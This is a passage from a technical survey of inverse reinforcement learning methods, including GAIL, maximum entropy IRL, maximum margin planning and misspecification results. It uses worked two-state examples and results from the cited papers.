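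RCAL minimises the objective by boosting. Each round fits a classification tree to the functional gradient and adds it to the score, so the designer does not have to supply features for a reward. The highway test had 729 states and five actions. SCIRL, the inverse reinforcement learning method that came closest to RCAL, used 3,645 features, one for each state-action pair, while RCAL used 30 trees. With five expert trajectories and 100 random ones of ten steps each, the two methods performed about equally well, though RCAL reached its best performance with shorter expert trajectories. With only the expert's trajectories, SCIRL did poorly because the routine for finding a policy for its reward did not converge.

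Further tests used 100 randomly generated MDPs, with 100 sets of demonstrations for each. RCAL did best, and about ten trees were enough. With the penalty set to zero, RCAL is a plain boosted classifier. Adding the penalty to that classifier helped slightly when only the expert's records were available and much more with the random trajectories. However, exactly one state in ten had a reward in these problems, so they fit RCAL's assumption. The penalty might do harm on a task with rewards in most states.

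### A likelihood in place of a margin

Levine, Popović and Koltun dropped the margin a year after FIRL, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). They assume that the expert chooses actions at random but is more likely to choose better ones. They select a reward by balancing how probable it makes the demonstrations against a preference for simple rewards. A mistake by the expert then makes the demonstrations somewhat less probable, whereas FIRL has to find a reward that makes the mistake optimal. In their tests, this led FIRL to learn an overly complex reward.

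The reward itself is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel defines the similarity of two states with features x and y:

k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ Λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

The method learns β and the weights Λᵢ together with the reward. If Λᵢ is close to zero, feature i has no effect on similarity and drops out of the reward. This lets the method learn nonlinear rewards and select features. The likelihood is generally not convex, so the method restarts the optimisation several times.

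The main test was a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive in squares that were both within three squares of one colour and within two of another, negative in squares near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. Many of the 128 binary features were irrelevant. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on new grids.

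The margin-based methods that Levine and colleagues tried, among them LEARCH and boosted MMP, did worse than their own method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using margins, because they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards and most of the demonstrations came from the same stochastic model of the expert that their method assumes. The result also held with human demonstrations in the highway simulator, which is a fairer test. They expect linear maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as their method when good features are already known.

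### The choice of cost class

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, return to the game between a learner and an imaginary opponent, and treat the set of costs open to the opponent as a design choice. Call this set C. The learner's problem is then to

minimise over π the maximum over c in C of (expected cost of π − expected cost of the expert)

Abbeel and Ng's matching method and Syed and Schapire's game both look for a policy that does as well as possible relative to the expert under the worst-case cost function in a set C, where every cost in C is linear in the features. Ho and Ermon prove that, with a bonus for random behaviour, solving this problem for a general C is equivalent to inferring a cost from C and then running reinforcement learning on it. If no cost in C explains the expert's behaviour well, the learner is not guaranteed to behave like the expert.

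At the other extreme, C could contain every function of states and actions with values between −1 and 1. The worst cost is then 1 wherever the learner goes more often than the expert and −1 wherever it goes less often, so the maximum is the sum of the absolute differences in discounted visit counts. In the example with two binary features, where the maximum over the linear class was zero, this sum is 20, the largest possible. It is zero only if the visit counts are identical, which makes the two policies the same in every state they visit.

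Such a large class is of little use with a finite number of demonstrations. Almost all of the expert's estimated counts would be zero in a large state space, and exact matching would forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do. Ho and Ermon therefore allow any negative cost but add a penalty that depends on the expert's data. With their choice of penalty, finding the cost turns into training a classifier D(s, a), called a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. For given visit counts, the best discriminator is

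D = learner's count / (learner's count + expert's count)

and the learner's cost is log D. Suppose the expert in the two-state example has counts of (4, 6) and the learner always switches, which gives (5.26, 4.74). Ignoring actions, D is 0.57 in A and 0.44 in B, so the costs are −0.57 and −0.82. B is cheaper, and the learner has a reason to spend more time there. If the counts become equal, D is one half everywhere and the cost is constant. As in the projection algorithm, an exact match leaves no informative reward behind.

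In practice, both the discriminator and the policy are neural networks. The algorithm, known as GAIL, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates these records from the expert's more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to lower its expected cost, log D, while limiting how much its behaviour changes.

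This is how generative adversarial networks are trained. One network generates images, and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. If the discriminator is ideal, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its distribution of visits and the expert's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with direct copying of the expert's actions and with neural-network versions of two methods that use linear costs, Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's. The linear-cost methods came close to the expert in most cases on three small tasks, including balancing a pole, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker called Ant. GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost all the larger tasks and matched the expert on a simulated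 humanoid, where copying never exceeded 60%. Copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a reaching task.

All three cost-based methods had the same amount of practice in the simulator, so the results on the larger tasks strongly suggest that the linear class was too small. However, the cost log D is always negative, so the learner is rewarded on every step. In a task that ends when the robot falls, this favours staying upright whatever the demonstrations contain. GAIL also needed about as much practice as training the expert on the true cost.

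### What neural costs give up

A neural cost is not linear in its parameters, so the inner maximisation is no longer convex. The discriminator may miss a difference between learner and expert that other weights would detect, and the training loss is not enough to rule this out.

The convergence proofs for the projection algorithm and for Syed and Schapire's game also require the forward solver to find the best policy for each round's reward. GAIL instead takes a small step towards a better policy. Small steps can fail to converge even in a simple game. If one player adjusts x to lower x·y and the other adjusts y to raise it, and they take turns making small changes, they circle the solution at (0, 0) without reaching it. Syed and Schapire's learner also cycles, but their algorithm returns the mixture of all its policies, whereas GAIL keeps only the latest one.

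Finally, the bounds on demonstrations and rounds do not apply to a neural network reward, because they depend on k, the number of fixed features with unknown coefficients, and a network changes its features during training. Ho and Ermon's discriminators have 10,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone, but substituting that number for k would not produce a valid bound.

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also argues that neural rewards from adversarial methods are less transparent and that people cannot amend them. Its method selects features automatically and builds the reward from them. Polynomials of the state are natural candidates for such features, since matching the averages of x and x² matches the mean and variance of x. The product φ₁φ₂ that fixed the earlier example is also a polynomial.

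Both kinds of reward remain in use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 convergence rates depend on a linear reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which concerns imitation among several interacting agents, starts from Ho and Ermon's objective. It restates the result that one can swap the maximum over costs and the minimum over policies when the costs are unrestricted. The discriminators that people train are networks of a fixed size, which are a restricted class. That class is also not convex, because the average of two such networks is generally not another network of that size. The argument for the swap therefore doesn't carry over directly to these discriminators.

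## What the methods assume about the expert

A learner can infer a reward from behaviour only by assuming something about how the expert acts on that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* makes the strongest assumption, that the expert is optimal. Two of its three algorithms also require the learner to know the expert's whole policy. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert tries to maximise the reward but may fail. Ratliff and colleagues assume only that the demonstrated routes are worth copying.

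### An expert who hesitates

Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in A, leaves with probability 1/6 at each step, and stays in B once there. Its discounted time in A is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 5/6) = 4, so its feature expectations are (4, 6).

A policy is optimal exactly when every action it takes is optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This expert sometimes stays in A and sometimes leaves, so for it to be optimal, both actions must be equally good there, which requires V(A) = V(B). Since V(A) = 4R_A + 6R_B and V(B) = 10R_B, this means R_A = R_B. Only constant rewards make this expert optimal, even though it always ends up in B and never goes back. Treating the expert as if it always stayed in A, its more common action there, does not help, because an expert who would stay in either state is also optimal only under constant rewards.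 Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm also ends with a constant reward if it runs for enough rounds, as it did for the expert who always switches.

Abbeel and Ng describe their expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a linear reward, but their guarantee does not even require it to try. A learner that matches (4, 6) earns what this expert earns under any linear reward, faults included. (Syed and Schapire's game can do better if the designer knows that time in B is good.)

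The learner matches the expert's feature expectations but may behave differently in individual runs. The projection algorithm's mixture for (4, 6) stays in A for the whole run a third of the time, whereas this expert is still in A after 25 steps in only about 1% of runs.

Maximum margin planning (MMP), introduced by Ratliff and colleagues, is designed to learn to follow the teacher's routes, even bad ones. A teacher who wavers between routes is a bigger problem, because the planner always returns a single best route.

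### Four sources of error

Demonstrations can mislead a learner because there are too few of them, a problem that more data fixes. They can also mislead it, however much data there is, because the expert makes random mistakes, is consistently wrong, or responds to something the learner cannot see.

For the hesitant expert, the discounted time in A varies between trajectories with a standard deviation of about 2.35, so an average over 100 trajectories has a standard error of about 0.24. Some policy can still attain any such average, because the discounted feature counts of every path that starts in A lie on the line between (10, 0) and (1, 9). This is no longer true when transitions are random. If switching worked only half the time, an agent that always tried to reach B would have feature expectations of (1.82, 8.18), and no policy could spend more time in B on average. An expert who succeeded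 at the first attempt would still produce a trajectory with (1, 9). A learner with only this demonstration would be trying to match a lucky outcome, and its feature expectations could get no closer than 1.16 to (1, 9).

Random mistakes do not average out in the same way. Suppose the expert wants to be in B, but in A it presses the wrong button five times out of six. Every mistake reduces its time in B, so with more data the estimate converges to (4, 6) rather than the (1, 9) the expert was aiming for.

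An expert's systematic bias looks like a preference to the learner. Suppose state B gives a reward of 1 per step, state A gives nothing, and switching carries a penalty of 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving from A to B gains 9 − 2 = 7. A short-sighted expert with γ = 0.5 values the move at 1 − 2 = −1 and stays in A. A learner that is given the switching penalty but assumes γ = 0.9 infers that B is worth at most 2/9 ≈ 0.22 more per step than A, when the true difference is 1. A learner that matches this expert also stays in A and gets no reward. Further demonstrations would only make either learner more confident.

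The fourth source of error can make an optimal expert look random. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from their choices over time. They point out that an MDP usually has a single best action in each state, so an optimal policy should not be random. Recorded behaviour nearly always is random, however, and econometricians explain the randomness by assuming that the decision maker sees more of the state than the observer does.

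The hesitant expert could be optimal if it sees something the learner cannot. Suppose A has a light that is green one-sixth of the time, independently at each step, and leaving on red carries a penalty of 20. If B gives a reward of 1 per step and A gives nothing, the best policy is to wait for green, and the expert earns 6. An observer who cannot see the light records an expert who leaves at random with probability 1/6. A learner that matches (4, 6) without seeing the light leaves on red five times out of six, and its expected total is about −5.1. A learner that treats the waiting as a mistake and always leaves at once does worse, with an expected total of about −7.7.

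The expert with the wrong button and the expert with the light produce identical records. Correcting the behaviour helps with the first expert but does harm with the second, so the designer needs other information to tell them apart.

### The need for a clear winner

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) criticise margin methods for depending on a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than all other behaviour. They say such a reward often does not exist, either because the expert is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out part of the state.

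The defence of MMP is that it already allows for errors, with slack variables and with margins that grow with the loss. A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose that drivers choose among three separate routes, that the loss between any two routes is 10, and that the features let the learner set the three costs independently. If 60% of drivers take route 1 and 20% take each of the others, making route 1 cheaper by d, up to 10, gives an average slack of

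0.6 × (10 − d) + 0.4 × (10 + d) = 10 − 0.2d

With a small λ, the optimal solution is d = 10 and the planner takes the popular route. The slack accounts for the margin violations from the 40% of drivers who took a different route.

But if the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, the average slack is

0.4 × (10 − d) + 0.6 × (10 + d) = 10 + 0.2d

and the best choice is d = 0. All three routes then cost the same, and the planner has no reason to prefer the most popular one. In this example, "one clear winner" therefore means a route that more than half the drivers take. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their tests, leaves the threshold at one half.

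Loss scaling helps when routes overlap, because variants of the same route no longer count as competing routes. Suppose routes 2 and 3 differ in only one cell, so the loss between them is only 1. The program then makes route 1 cost 9 more, and the planner follows the road that 60% of drivers share. Ratliff and colleagues give another reason to scale the margin. With the same margin for every wrong route, their regret bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the domain.

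MMP works well when an expert's demonstrations vary slightly around one preferred route, but poorly when people divide among several distinct routes. Ziebart and colleagues are right that slack does not solve this problem.

### Too many ways to match

Their second objection is to feature matching. When the expert is not optimal, many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them. In the two-state example, all of these behaviours have feature expectations of (4, 6):

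- Stay in A for good in 1/3 of runs, and go to B for good in the other 2/3.
- Leave A with probability 1/6 at each step and remain in B.
- Switch at every step in 70% of runs, and go to B for good in the other 30%.

The three earn the same under every reward that is linear in the features, so apprenticeship learning can use any of them, provided that the features are complete. Predicting what the expert will do next still requires choosing among them.

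Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that matches the expert's feature totals and is otherwise as random as possible, as measured by entropy. The idea is to add no preference between paths beyond what the features require. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path has the form

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the path's feature total and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The weights also maximise the probability of the demonstrations, and the learner can find them by gradient ascent because the problem is convex. At the best weights the model's feature totals equal the expert's, so it has the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's mixtures. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that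 assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

In the example with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, this model gives route 1 a reward ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than that of each other route. It reproduces the shares exactly, and a planner that uses its rewards takes route 1.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, which recorded its mileage on different kinds of road and its number of turns of each type. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The action-based model assumes that drivers choose a turn at each junction and favour turns from which the best remaining route is better.

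| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

MMP improves on the fastest route by about three percentage points of shared distance, and maximum entropy adds another three and a half. The action-based model also achieves most of that second gain, which suggests that modelling noise at all matters more than using this particular model. Maximum entropy also beat MMP in the later Google Maps comparison, so the result does not depend on one city or research team. The Pittsburgh test may understate the problem of noise, because the team discarded roughly 30% of the trips for being too short, circular or noisy.

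### The noise model is an assumption too

Maximum entropy replaces the assumption that the expert is optimal with the assumption that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. If a driver turns into a closed road by accident on 1% of trips and takes the open road otherwise, the inferred reward for the closed road is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 units lower than for the open road, though the driver may consider it far worse than that.

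Two noise models can also give different route probabilities for the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, where the first junction separates route 3 from a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives route 3 a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, because it divides the probability equally at each junction. Its probabilities change on the return trip, where the same routes pass through the junctions in a different order.

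Maximum causal entropy is a later version of the idea that adds a bonus for random choice at every step. For an expert with feature expectations (4, 6), a bonus weight of 1 and γ = 0.9, it gives B a reward ln 2/0.9 ≈ 0.77 higher per step than A. The corresponding policy moves from A to B, or stays in B, with probability 2/3 at every step. It matches the expert's feature expectations but leaves B a third of the time, which the hesitant expert never does.

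If only B gives a reward, the inferred reward is still useful, because a planner that uses it goes straight to B and earns 9 where the expert earned 6. A noise model can therefore correct mistakes that feature matching would copy. But if the expert was waiting for a green light, the same correction produces the total of −7.7.

The noise model uses softmax probabilities, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust show that an optimal expert produces these probabilities when the part of the state the observer misses consists of independent random shocks to each action's payoff, drawn from an extreme value distribution. This assumption does not cover a red light with a penalty of 20.

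### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model of the expert's behaviour are harmless. In their framework, the true reward and the expert's actual way of choosing actions produce a policy. The learner looks for a reward that would produce the same policy under the model it assumes. The model is robust to an error if the reward the learner finds always has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

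In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that the assumption of an optimal expert is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally, but it works for any expert who takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. Maximum causal entropy is between the two in robustness.

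Even the Boltzmann model cannot describe the expert with the wrong button, because in A that expert takes the worse action five times out of six. If the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, a learner using this model infers that staying is better in A. A planner using the inferred reward never leaves A and earns no true reward, so it does worse than the expert.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, though in 2022 they had thought that small errors in these quantities would probably do little damage. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even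 slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

This sensitivity to the discount factor arises because some changes to a reward have no effect on how policies compare at one discount factor but do at another. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never affects the comparison, whatever numbers Φ assigns to the states. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 therefore cannot determine whether the true reward includes 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the correct factor is 0.89, only 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) has no effect, and the remaining 0.01Φ(s′) can affect how policies compare. With Φ(B) = −1,000, that remainder is a penalty of 10 for every arrival in B.

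Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the rewards (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1) in the two-state example both produce a nearly even choice between the states, 50.02% to 49.98%, but they have opposite optimal policies. Skalse and Abate show that an error below 1 cannot be guaranteed for models like this one, in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward.

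These are worst-case results over a very wide range of rewards. Requiring the reward to be linear in a few state features excludes many of the damaging pairs, and Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a possible remedy, provided the true reward meets them. But a restricted reward can still be badly wrong when the error in the discount factor is large, as the example of the short-sighted expert shows.

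The results also concern recovering a reward, not imitating behaviour. Feature matching needs no model of how the expert chooses, but it needs the right discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the mixture that stays in A in a third of runs matches the hesitant expert's feature expectations exactly. At γ = 0.99, the expert's feature expectations are (5.7, 94.3) and the same mixture's are (34, 66), so if only B gives a reward, the learner earns about 28 less discounted reward than the expert.

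Learning the model of behaviour from the same demonstrations does not work in general. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot learn the reward and the behaviour model together from a single data set by preferring the simplest combination. An expert who stays in A might like A, or might like B and always choose the wrong action, and both explanations are simple.

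### Experts who are optimal only nearby

Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) uses a weaker assumption about the expert, requiring only that small changes to its path would make it worse. For example, a skilled driver may take every corner perfectly and still choose a slow route across town. The method can learn from how the driver takes the corners without assuming that the route is a good one.

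The method starts from the maximum entropy model, whose normalising constant Z requires a sum or integral over all possible paths. It replaces the total reward with a quadratic approximation around the demonstrated path, so that only nearby paths count. The approximate likelihood is high when the demonstration lies close to a peak in the total reward and the peak is steep. With a single action at distance x from a peak of curvature h, the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

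½ ln h − ½hx²

which is largest at h = 1/x². An expert who comes within 0.1 of the peak implies a curvature of 100, and one who misses by 0.5 implies a curvature of 4.

Levine and Koltun tested this on a navigation task where the reward had one peak surrounded by four pits. They produced locally optimal demonstrations by improving random paths until no small change increased the reward. Their method converged to the correct policy, but maximum entropy IRL and a method that learns values directly did not, even with 64 demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL also had to divide the continuous space into a grid, which caused part of its error.

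Given human demonstrations in a driving simulator, the method reproduced an aggressive driver's average speed almost exactly (158.1 km/h against 158.2 km/h). It was less accurate for a driver who followed other cars closely (97.5 km/h against 115.3 km/h).

Because it makes the weaker assumption, the method ignores the information about the reward contained in an expert's choice of the best overall route. It also needs smoothly varying features, deterministic transitions and fixed-length tasks.

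### Learning from a ranking

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) uses several demonstrators of different ability. Someone sorts them into ranks, and a quadratic program finds weights of length at most 1 that maximize the gaps in value between neighbouring ranks. Slack variables allow for some mistakes in the ranking.

The ranking can provide information that even the best demonstrator does not. Suppose one demonstrator has feature expectations of (4, 6), another, who stays in A, has (10, 0), and someone judges the first to be better. The weights must then satisfy 4w_A + 6w_B > 10w_A, so B is worth more than A. A planner with these weights goes straight to B and does better than both demonstrators.

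Castro and colleagues stress a different benefit of ranked policies, which can show how bad an area is even when the expert avoids it. In their test, a 16-by-16 room had much better rewards in the even rows than in the odd ones, but the optimal policy did not reveal the difference. They trained their program on policies of four ranks, including some that followed the odd rows. The policy it learned scored at least 20% higher than the one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The comparison favors ranking, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm received only the expert's policy and the lower-ranked policies differed in exactly the way that mattered.

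The paper has had little scrutiny. A conference rejected it in 2011, and Castro posted it almost unchanged eight years later, when he no longer had the code or the data.

A ranking also has to measure expertise. In an application to taxis in Hangzhou, Castro and colleagues ranked drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. A driver can score well by being good at finding passengers, by being lucky, or by accepting long, badly paid trips, and the program would treat all three as expertise.

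## Whether the learned reward is the expert's reward

A learned reward is most valuable where no expert has acted, because a planner can apply it to a new road or map. Abbeel and Ng give this as a reason for learning a reward, noting that reinforcement learning rests on the idea that a reward is a more transferable description of a task than a policy. But their guarantee covers only performance in the MDP in which the expert acted, and they state that the learned weights may differ from the expert's.

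*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* connects the problem to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a pattern fitted to their old behaviour stops predicting what they do. Predicting behaviour after such a change requires knowing the rewards people actually face, and a reward that only reproduces their old behaviour may not be enough.

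### Five driving styles

The driving simulation is Abbeel and Ng's only test with human demonstrations, and the only one for which they print learned weights. The car travels along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. Its five actions steer it into one of the lanes or onto the ground on either side of the road. Because it cannot slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision.

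Five of the 15 features record the car's position across the road. The other ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, rounded to a car length, with a distance of zero meaning a collision. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
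- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars in it.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore other cars.

For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and picked a policy by inspection. The table shows the share of time for three of the styles and the reward weights that produced each chosen policy.

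| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 | 0.066 |
| | Learned policy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 | 0.076 |
| | Weight | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.000 |
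| | Learned policy | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| | Weight | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane | Demonstrator | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Weight | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm could mimic every driving style, at least to the eye. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so they could not measure how much of that reward the learned policies obtained. They add that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense. The weight on collisions is negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one, and the nice driver's highest weight is on the right lane.

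Other weights are harder to read as preferences. The middle-lane driver never entered the side lanes or left the road, so the demonstration contains nothing about which of these would be worst. Yet the weights put the right lane far below the left lane, and both of them far below driving off the road. If roadworks closed the middle lane, an agent that planned with these weights would probably take to the grass. (The table leaves out nine weights for the distance to other cars. They would have to make up a gap of about 0.27 to keep the agent on the road.)

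The likely explanation is how the algorithm sets its weights. They point from the current mixture's feature expectations towards the expert's, so each position's weight is proportional to the expert's share of time there minus the mixture's share. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the five position weights should add up to zero, and they do for all five styles, to within rounding. For the middle-lane style, the weights imply that the earlier policies spent almost twice as long in the right lane as in the left, and about 33 times as long in the right lane as off the road on the right. The low weight on the right lane therefore reflects the algorithm's own earlier attempts, and a different starting policy might have reversed the order.

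Selecting policies by hand also favours sensible weights, because a person who knew the intended style chose a candidate that drove that way and kept its weights. The experiment is good evidence that two minutes of driving and 15 features can be enough to reproduce a style in the same simulator, but it did not include a test on a different road.

### The reward as a classifier

An interpretation by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, fits these weights well. In a post on Arbital, he treats them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner, and the max-margin loop as a contest in which the learner tries to pass for the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function. Christiano accepts that name too, because he expects the classifier to converge towards a reward for "successful human-like performance", but he prefers "classifier" as the less loaded term.

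He gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the agent cannot learn to do so. The classifier may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule may chase stars and score poorly, even if it could have matched the human's score.

Suppose the two features in the example are score and stars, and the human's totals are (0.8, 0.2). Once the agent reaches (0.8, 0), it has matched the human's score, and the next weights are (0, 0.2). Someone who read these weights as values would conclude that the human cares only about stars. If the best policy for this reward has totals of (0.1, 0.05), an agent that follows it sees its score fall from 0.8 to 0.1. The projection algorithm would give this policy a probability of only about 2% in its mixture, because adding the policy hardly reduces the distance to the human's totals.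 The failure therefore mainly affects someone who keeps the last reward and plans with it.

Christiano's remedy is to change the demonstration. The human inspects the classifier, stops collecting stars, and plays for as high a score as possible without doing anything that would identify the player as human. The classifier then trains again, and the process repeats. With linear weights, the human may be able to read the coefficients directly. Christiano expects the task to be much harder in general, for instance when people and machines take different kinds of routes through the game.

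On this reading, a large weight marks a feature that still separates the expert from the learner's attempts. A feature the expert values highly can have a weight near zero if the learner already matches the expert on it. Christiano also concludes that the method will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. This is true of the mixture, though a designer who picks one policy from the list may avoid some of the quirks.

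### An exit from the two-state example

The linear program of Ng and Russell avoids residual weights because it chooses a reward under which the expert is optimal. That reward can still fail in a new situation. Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is (0.5, 1), so that A is good and B is better. The expert goes to B and stays there. The program returns (−1, 1) for any expert who behaves this way. Both rewards make the same policy optimal, so an agent that plans with the learned reward acts optimally here.

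If the agent can no longer reach B and must choose at the start between staying in A forever and leaving for a total reward of 0, the learned reward leads it to the wrong choice. Staying is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 under the true reward but −10 under the learned reward, so the agent leaves and loses the 5.

The learned reward is very close to the true one in the usual sense, because multiplying (0.5, 1) by 4 and subtracting 3 gives (−1, 1), and neither operation changes the ranking of policies in the original MDP. Every policy there runs forever, so the subtraction lowers every total by 30. An agent that takes the exit avoids the subtraction from then on, so the exit changes the ranking.

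The program's bounds on the rewards determine the mistake. If the user had required rewards between 0 and 1, the program would have returned (0, 1), under which staying and leaving tie. But no choice of bounds is safe, because the demonstrations don't determine whether the agent should leave. An expert whose true reward was (−1, 1) would have behaved identically and would have wanted the agent to leave.

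### Averaging over the feasible set

Without further evidence, the learner can still choose among the feasible rewards by a better-founded rule. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call margin maximisation a heuristic, justified mainly when the aim is imitation. They consider three other ways to choose a policy for a new environment: take any feasible reward and hope it is the right one, guard against the worst feasible reward, or minimise the average loss over all of them. They prefer the average as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution.

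To minimize its average loss over the feasible rewards, the learner can plan with a single reward, their average, called the centroid. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. The loss also includes the best achievable value for each reward, but that does not depend on the learner's policy.

The feasible set is unbounded, so the average depends on which part of it is included. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a reward drawn uniformly from those with values between −1 and 1 can be more likely to make one policy optimal than another. They instead limit the value of each state and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards.

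For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, the centroid then assigns, after rescaling, a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each state the expert visits. For an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. This formula requires the expert to reach every state.

Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives an optimal policy under the true reward if the assumed model of the expert is correct. Finding the deterministic centroid also takes little data. About 120 trajectories suffice to find it exactly with 95% confidence if every trajectory is long enough and the expert visits 20 states, the rarest of which appears in 5% of trajectories.

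In a new environment, the centroid leads the agent to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reverses the arrow actions, so that "left" moves the agent right. The resulting policy was close to one that matched the expert's state and action visits as nearly as possible. The simulations show how the agent behaves but do not measure how much of a true reward it earns.

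The same reversal in the two-state example shows how repeating the expert's actions can go wrong. The expert's action in A was "switch", which now keeps the agent in A. The centroid gives that action a reward of 1, so the agent stays there and earns 5 under the true reward. An agent that plans with the linear program's reward, (−1, 1), goes to B and earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The linear program assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which is correct here, while the centroid allows any dependence on the action. The theory does not cover the exit, because Lazzati and Metelli assume the same states and actions in both environments and freely add constants to the centroid.

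### A second environment

More evidence can reduce the feasible set itself. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, with λ known. They assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Even then, a single environment leaves many rewards possible. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π:

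R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The function v is the expert's value function under that reward, and it cannot be determined from the policy. With N states and m actions, the reward consists of Nm numbers, but the policy fixes only N(m − 1) of them because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. In the two-state example, two of the four numbers remain free.

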